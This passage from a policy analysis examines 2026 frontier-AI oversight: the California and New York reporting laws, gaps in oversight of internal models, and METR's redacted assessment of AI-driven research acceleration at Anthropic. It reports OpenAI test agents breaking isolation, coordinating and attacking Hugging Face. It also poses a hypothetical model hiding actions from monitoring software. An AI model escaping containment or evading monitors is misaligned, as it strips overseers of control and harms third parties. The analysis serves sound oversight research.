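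The overall mission has been more stable. OpenAI has said since 2018 that AGI should benefit all of humanity, although *OpenAI Report Card* objects that the company dropped explicit references to safety from its mission statement during the restructuring. But a mission that broad is compatible with either releasing or withholding a model, so a regulator can learn little from it about what the company will do next.

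A company can also state its aims openly without disclosing incidents. Fortune (2026) reported that, days before OpenAI announced its research intern, evidence emerged that a group of its agents had taken over a German wiki page and that OpenAI had not disclosed it. OpenAI would have been required to disclose the takeover only if it had a duty to report incidents.

### What the lawsuits added

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had abandoned its nonprofit mission. If Musk had won, the court could have decided how far the mission binds the company. But in May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed. The jury never considered whether OpenAI had broken its promises, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's lawyer had argued that Musk donated without conditions, so there was no charitable trust for him to enforce, Michigan Public (2026)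 reported. That argument concerned a donor's rights and did not challenge the powers of the attorneys general.

The trial still produced new evidence, which led EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 organisations, to ask Bonta to revisit the 2025 agreement. The coalition wanted his office to investigate whether OpenAI had withheld details of a contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, according to The Sacramento Bee (2026). *OpenAI Report Card* says that OpenAI signed the contract about two months after the California agreement, and that Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and board member Adam D'Angelo held shares in Cerebras. Whether or not the complaint has merit, the coalition was using evidence from a private lawsuit to question a review that had relied on OpenAI's own account.

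After the Hugging Face attack, both attorneys general used their power to compel evidence. California served a subpoena on OpenAI in September 2026. Baker (2026) reported in November, in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, that Delaware had also served one. The regular meetings in California's agreement may have been useful, but subpoenas were still needed.

California sued both OpenAI's nonprofit and its company on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair-competition and public-nuisance law, not charity law. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. The court can judge those allegations without deciding what OpenAI ultimately wants to build. This supports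 the view that regulators need rules on conduct, because a duty to contain dangerous agents applies whatever a company uses them for.

Florida sued OpenAI in June, quoting the company's claim that safety is "core to our mission" and arguing that its safety assurances to the public were false, according to PPC Land. Such cases could make companies more careful about what they promise. They could also make companies vaguer about their aims, because opponents can quote a precise aim against them. A rule that applied only to companies with ambitious public goals would also encourage vagueness, since a company could avoid the rule by saying less about its goals.

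Regulators can use a developer's stated aims to decide what to ask it, and can ask it to state those aims in a form they can check. OpenAI supports mandatory public tracking of progress towards self-improvement, and in November 2026 it proposed common limits on AI capability. Its next research target is due in March 2028, but the company did not explain in its September post how it will decide whether it has succeeded. Regulators could ask OpenAI to write down the test now, just as the FDA requires device manufacturers to set their pass marks before they retrain a model.

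## California and New York: laws that require developers to report

OpenAI mostly decided for itself what to publish about its aims and progress. California and New York have passed laws that limit this choice by requiring frontier developers to report their safety practices, serious incidents and the risks of models that only their own staff use. Neither law requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. Officials are supposed to learn from the reports whether they need stricter rules and what those rules should be.

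### The evidence dilemma

AI changes so fast that lawmakers who act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the California law, calls this the evidence dilemma. It extends Collingridge's dilemma by adding the danger that a bad rule, like a technology, can become hard to change.

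One response is to let companies design their own safety practices, since they hold most of the technical expertise, but require them by law to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Government bodies then check the companies' claims. Experts convened by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, first set out this "trust but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). State senator Scott Wiener then expanded a pending bill, SB 53, to follow their advice. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also supports starting with mandatory transparency, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

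SB 53 makes developers' reports more trustworthy but does less to help officials verify them. It gives officials documents and lets the attorney general sue over false ones, but it gives no agency the right to test a model or see the raw results of a company's tests.

### What the two laws require

*California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) took effect in January 2026. It covers any company that trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model above the state's compute threshold. Most duties fall only on "large" developers, those whose revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. This spares small firms, but it could also spare a company that had raised billions from investors and used its models only internally, since such a company might have almost no revenue. It would have to report serious incidents, but not its safety practices or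 the risks of its internal models. The state could not fine it under SB 53 for failing to report, because the penalties apply only to large developers.

A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects. These include how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

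The state doesn't decide what a developer should commit to in its framework, but a developer that violates its own framework is breaking the law. This resembles the FDA's change control plans, except that the FDA reviews each plan before the manufacturer can use it. A California developer can rewrite its framework at any time, provided it publishes any material change within 30 days and explains the reason.

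When a large developer releases a new or "substantially modified" model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The developer explains in its own framework what counts as substantial.

Both states define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A model that only employees use therefore does not count as deployed, and the company does not have to publish a report on it. Large developers must, however, regularly send the state a confidential summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use. In California, the summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services.

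Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

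Only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm.

The original version of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* was tougher than the current law. It would have let the state seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. It would also have let the attorney general read the unredacted safety protocols, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. Amendments she signed in March 2026 replaced most of the text with California's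 and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent.

| Duty | California, in force | New York, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Register with the state | None | Large developers, with renewal at least every two years |
| Summarise risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule the state agrees to |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe it happened |
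| Report an imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Protect whistleblowers | Safety staff | No provision |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| State's first public summary of incidents | Due from January 2027 | Due from January 2028 |

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company that could receive one, while EU fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide revenue.

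California's SB 53 requires large developers to let covered employees report dangers anonymously and to update them every month on the investigation. If an employee shows that retaliation contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. But these rules cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that narrowed who is eligible. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

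Illinois has also enacted a law based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

### Three gaps in the oversight of internal models

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper examined how the two state laws, the EU's rules and a federal bill treat internal deployment. They found three gaps, which they trace to the assumption, inherited from product regulation, that a company first develops something and then releases it.

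One gap in both state laws is unclear scope. A developer's framework must explain how the company reviews risks before using a model "extensively" internally, but neither law defines "extensively". It could refer to the number of employees using the model, the hours it runs or how much the company relies on its work. An AI system that helps to build its successor does useful work and is also part of a research project, so a company can plausibly describe it as either.

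Another gap is that the laws check compliance at fixed points while internal models change continuously. Customers want a stable product, which gives developers a reason to release distinct versions, but they have less reason to do so for models used inside the company. Staff can retrain an internal model daily, connect it to new tools or split it into several variants, and the company decides which of these changes are large enough to disclose.

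The remaining gap is that officials know only what the company tells them about an internal model, because no outsiders use it. In both states the company sends summaries without the underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper found no independent way to verify the summaries.

This leads to a circular problem. A regulator normally establishes that a company falls under its authority and then demands information. With internal models, the regulator needs some of that information, such as training compute and what the model can do, to establish its authority. Kwon and Casper's clearest example is the federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The Department of Energy could require a developer to hand over code, training data and weights, but it would first have to know that the developer was covered. A company that released nothing could run a powerful model for years without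 anyone asking for this information.

The problem is less serious for well-known companies, since officials already know that OpenAI, for example, trains frontier models. But even then, they can't ask for a model's test results if they don't know the model exists.

New York's amended law closes part of the information gap. A large developer must register before developing or operating a frontier model in the state. Kwon and Casper credited the law for this but pointed out that registration reveals who the developers are, not what models they have. The registration form asks for names, addresses, major owners and contacts. Developers must also report every three months unless New York agrees to a different schedule. The new office that runs the law can write further rules, which might define "extensively" or specify what a summary must contain.

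California has begun to address verification with two bills Newsom signed in 2026: SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) still lists mandatory independent oversight among its recommendations for the future. Neither state has closed the scope gap or required companies to report each significant change to an internal model.

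### Twelve updates between two summaries

Suppose that a large developer covered by both laws sends its quarterly summaries on 4 January and 5 April 2027. In between, it updates an internal research model every Monday, 12 times in all. Each update lets the model finish research tasks 4 percent faster (the figures are invented). By the end of March its speed has risen by a factor of

1.04^12 ≈ 1.60

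| Date | What happens | What California must be told | What New York must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January | Company summarises its latest risk assessment | The summary | The summary |
| 11 January to 29 March | Twelve weekly updates | Nothing | Nothing |
| 8 February | Staff let the model start training runs without approval | Nothing | Nothing |
| 22 February | Staff discover that the model has hidden its actions from monitoring software during ordinary work | By 9 March, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | By 25 February, on the same condition |
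| 5 April | Next summary is due | A summary of any new assessment | A summary of any new assessment |
| 19 April | Company releases the model | Public report by the same day | Public report by the same day |

The change on 8 February may matter more than all the weekly updates, because it lets the model help train other models without a person checking each run. The company's own framework might require a new assessment at that point, but even then the states would not hear about it until April.

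The April summary could also be out of date. If the company did its last assessment in mid-February, six more updates would follow, and the model in use would be about 27 percent faster than the one in the summary. In California the company could choose to report every six months, if that was reasonable. The model would then get 25 updates between summaries and become about 2.7 times as fast.

The company also decides whether the deception on 22 February was serious enough to report. The law prohibits it from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses a mistaken statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. Boeing's engineers might well have met that standard when they decided in June 2016 that MCAS needed no redesign.

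Kwon and Casper suggest tying new assessments to events, such as a model gaining a dangerous ability or access to sensitive infrastructure. That would cover the change on 8 February, though officials would still depend on the company to report it. A limit on the total computing a model may use before its next assessment would be easier to verify. But it could trigger assessments of models that use a lot of computing harmlessly and miss dangerous ones that need very little.

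### The first year of SB 53

The law had its first major test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Most of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, according to *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026). OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities and had turned off the usual safeguards. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet and coordinated the attack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days and accessed five customer datasets.

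This was the kind of internal risk lawmakers had in mind, yet California decided it did not meet the threshold for a report. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener blamed the law's narrow scope. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, two years earlier.

The definitions help explain the result. There were no reports of death or injury, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Whether the deception category applies is less clear, since the agents did get around OpenAI's controls. But they did so during a hacking test, and the law excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it.

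The legislature set the threshold so high that it undercut its own answer to the evidence dilemma. A law meant to produce evidence before a disaster should collect reports of near misses, but this one mostly covers incidents in which someone has already been hurt. The FCC, by comparison, requires SpaceX to report close approaches between satellites every six months.

Drawing on an investigation, California's November lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the company had acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, at most a third of them. The state seeks penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant and also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations, according to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*.

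In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated its duty to follow its published framework. The group said OpenAI had released its latest models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Outsiders could make this complaint only because the law requires companies to publish their promises and keep them. But outsiders can't enforce the law themselves, since only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

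Routine filings are harder to judge because incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public-records law. The state's first anonymised account of incidents is not due until January 2027, and it need not cover the internal-use summaries.

It is also unclear how well the states can interpret the reports they receive. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and more information about serious incidents, and that it must prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. One contributor to their report has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic and a third OpenAI, which suggests that the state competes with developers for staff. New York will charge large developers for the cost of running its law, so its office should at least have a steady income. Narayan proposes that states share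 confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. That could let several states pool their expertise, but it would not make it easier to check a summary that leaves out the test data.

The incidents changed some positions. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The resulting November recommendations include wider incident reporting, safety standards written by the state, and independent testing both during training and after release. They would move California away from letting companies choose their own standards, after less than a year of that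 approach.

A bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would create a federal framework and, for three years, override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Unless the federal framework included similar reporting, officials could lose much of the evidence they have only begun to collect under the state laws.

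### Disclosing how AI builds AI

The state laws require developers to report on catastrophic risk from internal models, but not on how much of a company's research those models do. A developer could use AI to halve the time it needs to build its next model, conclude that this creates no catastrophic risk, and send the state a summary saying so. Officials would then not learn about the faster development, which affects how soon every later model will arrive.

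In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a federal disclosure rule to fill this gap. The rule would require major developers to reveal whether, and how extensively, they use their own AI to develop new models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that a White House task force was working out the government's relationship with AI companies at the time. The proposal fits Toh's argument in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026) that safeguards must cover risky uses out of public view as well as public releases.

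Critics usually object that such rules burden companies and inform their rivals. The burden seems modest if the rule asks for figures that companies already collect. OpenAI, for example, measured how often its research agents needed human help and published the result in September. Requiring records of every experiment would be a far greater burden and might produce more records than any agency could read.

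The concern about rivals is more serious, because the details most useful to officials are also the most sensitive. Anthropic's chief executive said in 2025 that AI wrote about 90 percent of the company's code. Competitors can learn little from that figure, but officials can't learn much from it either about whether AI is speeding up research. Officials would learn more from knowing which experiments agents run without approval, how much time the agents save and which methods they have improved, but those details would also be valuable to competitors.

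Kwon and Casper accept that developers have legitimate secrets and that disclosures can leak. They answer that banks, nuclear plants and drug companies already give regulators confidential information, under rules that keep it from the public. This answers the worry about publication well but is weaker on theft, because an office holding every frontier developer's research plans would attract spies. Officials or independent evaluators could reduce that risk by examining the most sensitive records at the company, as an outside evaluator has tried at Anthropic, and taking away only their conclusions.

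## An outside evaluator inside Anthropic: what it saw and what it could publish

From August to October 2026, Anthropic let METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) study internal records of a kind that the California and New York laws allow the company to keep private. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. It wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speedup came from using AI to do the research.

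The answers appeared on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. It also disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### Eleven weeks of access

METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the evaluation for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR's own list of the data, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also includes measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a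 future model.

Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR worked from records and interviews and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. It therefore relied on scores that Anthropic supplied for those models. Midway through the evaluation, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion on that question.

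METR kept control of its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text, but METR could disclose the removal and whether a finding depended on the removed information.

METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work. METR's staff therefore depended on Anthropic much less than the Boeing employees who certified the 737 MAX for the FAA depended on Boeing. But METR needs companies to give it access, and it acknowledged that it could lose access later if it criticised redactions.

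In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team now had "employee-like access". This makes the team's members embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work inside a company with nearly the same access as employees. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic kept the authority to require some redactions.

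### How METR measured the pace

METR's estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. Epoch AI's original index gives every benchmark a difficulty and every model a capability. The further a model's capability exceeds a benchmark's difficulty, the closer its expected score comes to 100 percent:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise as C increases relative to D. A program finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Researchers can then compare an old model with a new one even if the two were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

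METR's main estimate is that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic's models improve about as much in one year as they previously did in two. For models that Anthropic never released, METR used the date when most employees could start using them.

The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score. Anthropic's models now solve most of the tasks in many benchmarks. If one model solves 96 tasks out of 100 and the next solves 98, the size of the improvement depends on how hard the last few tasks are, which an analyst has to assume. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Outsiders who test released models have similar trouble. Kinniment, Shetty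 and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated how good its models were, which would make the later gains look too large. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR did not settle on either.

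Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Their conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. METR was unsure how far the gains carry over to messier tasks, which make up much of a researcher's work.

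### How much of the speedup came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speedup. METR described this estimate as a guess with substantial uncertainty. If the pace had doubled, for example, the estimate would imply that without AI, Anthropic would have been improving its models at 1.2 times the old rate.

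AI mostly helped people work faster. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but now try far more ideas. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". METR also found no bottleneck to progress, such as a shortage of data or computing power.

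In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. That seems inconsistent with the company improving its models only twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) offers a way to reconcile the figures. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted text.

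Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and better methods. Suppose that each contributes one unit of progress a year, two in all. To reach four units without faster growth in compute, researchers have to get three from better methods, three times as many as before. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

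research output = √(labour × experiment compute)

and tripling the output with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's share in it, and gets a range of 4 to 9. The figure rises to perhaps 10 because the easiest improvements go first and later ones take more work. All of this depends on a very simple model, and Cotra stresses that the true number could be much higher or lower.

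The match with the Slack polls may be a coincidence. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and months earlier it had criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey. That criticism came in its May 2026 review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report that deals with AI doing research. Anthropic had argued, partly from the survey, that this posed a very low risk of catastrophe. METR objected to the sample size, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR had found in its own earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to questions of this kind.

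METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had come out since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original report alone. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raised similar doubts about a later productivity figure and suggested that a third party run the surveys.

Counts of computer code have a different weakness, which is that they can overstate gains in productivity. Anthropic disclosed in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were producing 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from the same figure that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, which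 is about as much as anyone outside the company could work out. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagreed with the result.

### Models that only employees use

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's newer internal models make it hard to believe that progress jumped once, with Mythos, without a lasting change of pace. Someone who looks only at the released models could reasonably believe that. Adding the internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 times, a figure Anthropic had published with one of its released models, to about 1.9 times. At the higher rate, a year brings almost 23 months' worth of progress at the old pace, compared with a little over 20 at the lower rate.

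The two estimates show how much unreleased models change the measured pace, but not how far ahead of public models the unreleased ones are on a given day. That lead also depends on what Anthropic decides to sell. In August the company disclosed an internal "Model 2" that appeared more powerful than Mythos and that it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

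### Three accounts of "a factor of 2"

A doubling matters because it is a warning threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules. Anthropic considers progress dramatically accelerated if its models are improving, or are about to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if the speedup plausibly comes from AI.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company judged that it had not met the threshold, though SiliconANGLE quotes it as being "less confident in this assessment" than before.

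METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below a factor of 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Brinsa reports that Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. However, it thought those models might already have crossed the warning threshold, and it found that the public report understated the acceleration overall. Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

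The public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it would have been just as accurate if the estimate had been 1.1. Readers could not tell that Anthropic's estimate was so close to the threshold. This wording would not violate a law against false statements. It might violate a law against misleading ones, but a court would have to decide how close to a threshold a company must be before it has to tell the public.

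The correction also came late. The August report covered events only up to 15 July, about a month before publication. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, could have asked for an outside review but had not, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR's review came out almost four months after the cut-off date. That same week, Anthropic told prospective investors in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. SpaceX, too, gave investors a franker account of its orbital data centres than it gave in its licence application.

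Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. That is a fair reading of METR's headline number, but METR measured the speedup against a different baseline from the one in Anthropic's policy. The policy uses the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much, while METR used the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025. METR conceded that this period may have been unusually slow for Anthropic, and a faster baseline would make the speedup smaller.

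### What Anthropic removed

| What METR saw | What METR could publish |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores for internal models | Estimates of the speedup, with their ranges |
| Interviews and staff polls | Some remarks and the average answer |
| Data on training compute | That faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration |
| Evidence on AI's share of the speedup | A guess of about 80 percent, without much of the reasoning |
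| Bottlenecks and forecasts | That METR saw no clear bottleneck, without the details |
| Estimates of progress in algorithms | Only that METR had seen them |
| Key intermediate measures | Only that METR had seen them |

Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. It reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

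Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. The second reason is partly about safety, since if fast, AI-driven progress is dangerous, publishing how to achieve it makes things worse. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public and had good reason to protect its lead. Either motive would lead to the same redactions, so an outsider cannot tell how much each contributed.

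METR had not always faced this problem. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might operate outside their developers' control. Except where the report noted otherwise, none of the four companies had withheld anything important to its conclusions.

In many fields the public accepts an expert's verdict without seeing the records. Shareholders, for example, read an auditor's opinion and not the company's invoices. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) objects that auditors have agreed methods and AI evaluators do not. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an outsider could verify. Other researchers need the evidence to find mistakes and develop better methods. They can argue about METR's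 benchmark estimate because they know which assumptions move it from 1.1 to 2.9, but they can do little with the 80 percent figure.

### Why readers cannot interpret the silence

One line of economic theory suggests that disclosure should not need a law. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that a firm may reveal what it knows because buyers will otherwise assume the worst.

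Suppose a seller's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The seller can prove its quality or stay silent, but cannot lie, and buyers pay what they expect the quality to be. If every seller stays silent, buyers pay 50, so any seller above 50 does better by disclosing. Buyers realise that the remaining silent sellers are between 0 and 50 and offer them 25, so those above 25 disclose too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain from disclosing.

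Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) that it stops early if disclosure is costly, for instance because competitors learn from it. Call the cost c. Sellers above some quality t disclose and those below it keep quiet, so buyers pay a silent seller the average of the quiet group, t/2. A seller exactly at t does equally well either way:

t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

If disclosure costs 20, every seller with quality below 40 stays silent, and buyers can no longer tell a seller of quality 5 from one of quality 39 who is protecting a trade secret. If it costs more than 50, even the best seller stays silent.

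Publishing evidence would probably do Anthropic considerable harm, and how much would depend on the evidence. A method that doubles the speed of research is worth far more to a competitor than one that adds 5 percent, so the most striking evidence may also be the most harmful to publish. Readers therefore cannot infer from the redactions whether progress is slower or faster than METR estimated. They would also disagree about which of these was bad news, because rapid progress might please an investor and alarm a regulator.

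The cancelled check on computing power is ambiguous for the same reason. A suspicious reader will infer that safety research gets a small share, but competitors would also like to know how Anthropic divides its computing power, which it names as an example of commercially sensitive information. Verrecchia's argument also helps to explain why METR could publish more in the spring, since evidence about whether agents might get out of control is of limited use to a company that wants to train a better model.

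METR's involvement reduced the problem. Unravelling works only if the audience knows the firm has something to reveal, and METR published a list of the kinds of evidence that exist. It could also publish conclusions that did Anthropic much less harm than the evidence would have.

A government office that kept the material secret could go further. If the harm from disclosure comes from competitors reading the evidence, showing it to officials in confidence should do little harm, provided it doesn't leak. Refusing to show it to them would then look much worse than redacting it for the public does. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full text.

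### What Anthropic's staff did not know

A subpoena would not produce a settled answer on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, because the company's staff do not have one. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic's employees disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI, and one thought the biggest factor was probably hiring. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research.

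Well-informed outsiders had underestimated the speedup. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's published estimate in late September was at least 1.5 times.

The most direct way to find out would be for Anthropic to take AI tools away from some of its research teams for a few months and compare their results with those of the other teams. Anthropic is unlikely to volunteer, because it would lose some of the speed it was trying to measure, and it already redacts evidence to stay ahead of its competitors.

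## Proposals to inspect developers continuously and limit the speed of improvement

Anthropic decided how long METR could stay, which checks it could finish and how much evidence it could publish. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would give some of those decisions to a public authority. Their supporters reason that no model stays current for long, so officials should oversee the company and how it improves its models. Some of the proposals would also let officials slow that improvement.

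### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that a law on frontier AI apply to certain companies, whatever models they have. In the paper's sample wording, the law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Officials could then look at everything risky the company does in developing AI, including how it guards its research and vets its staff.

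Laws that apply to models usually rely on a threshold of training compute, which has become a poorer guide to ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that training compute is getting harder to define. It is unclear whether computing lost in a failed training run counts if the developer restarts from a saved copy, or whether all customer use counts as training if a model keeps learning during it. A developer could also use a regulated model to find a more efficient design, then use that design to train a new model below the threshold. A rule triggered by dangerous abilities would avoid these problems, but it would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities.

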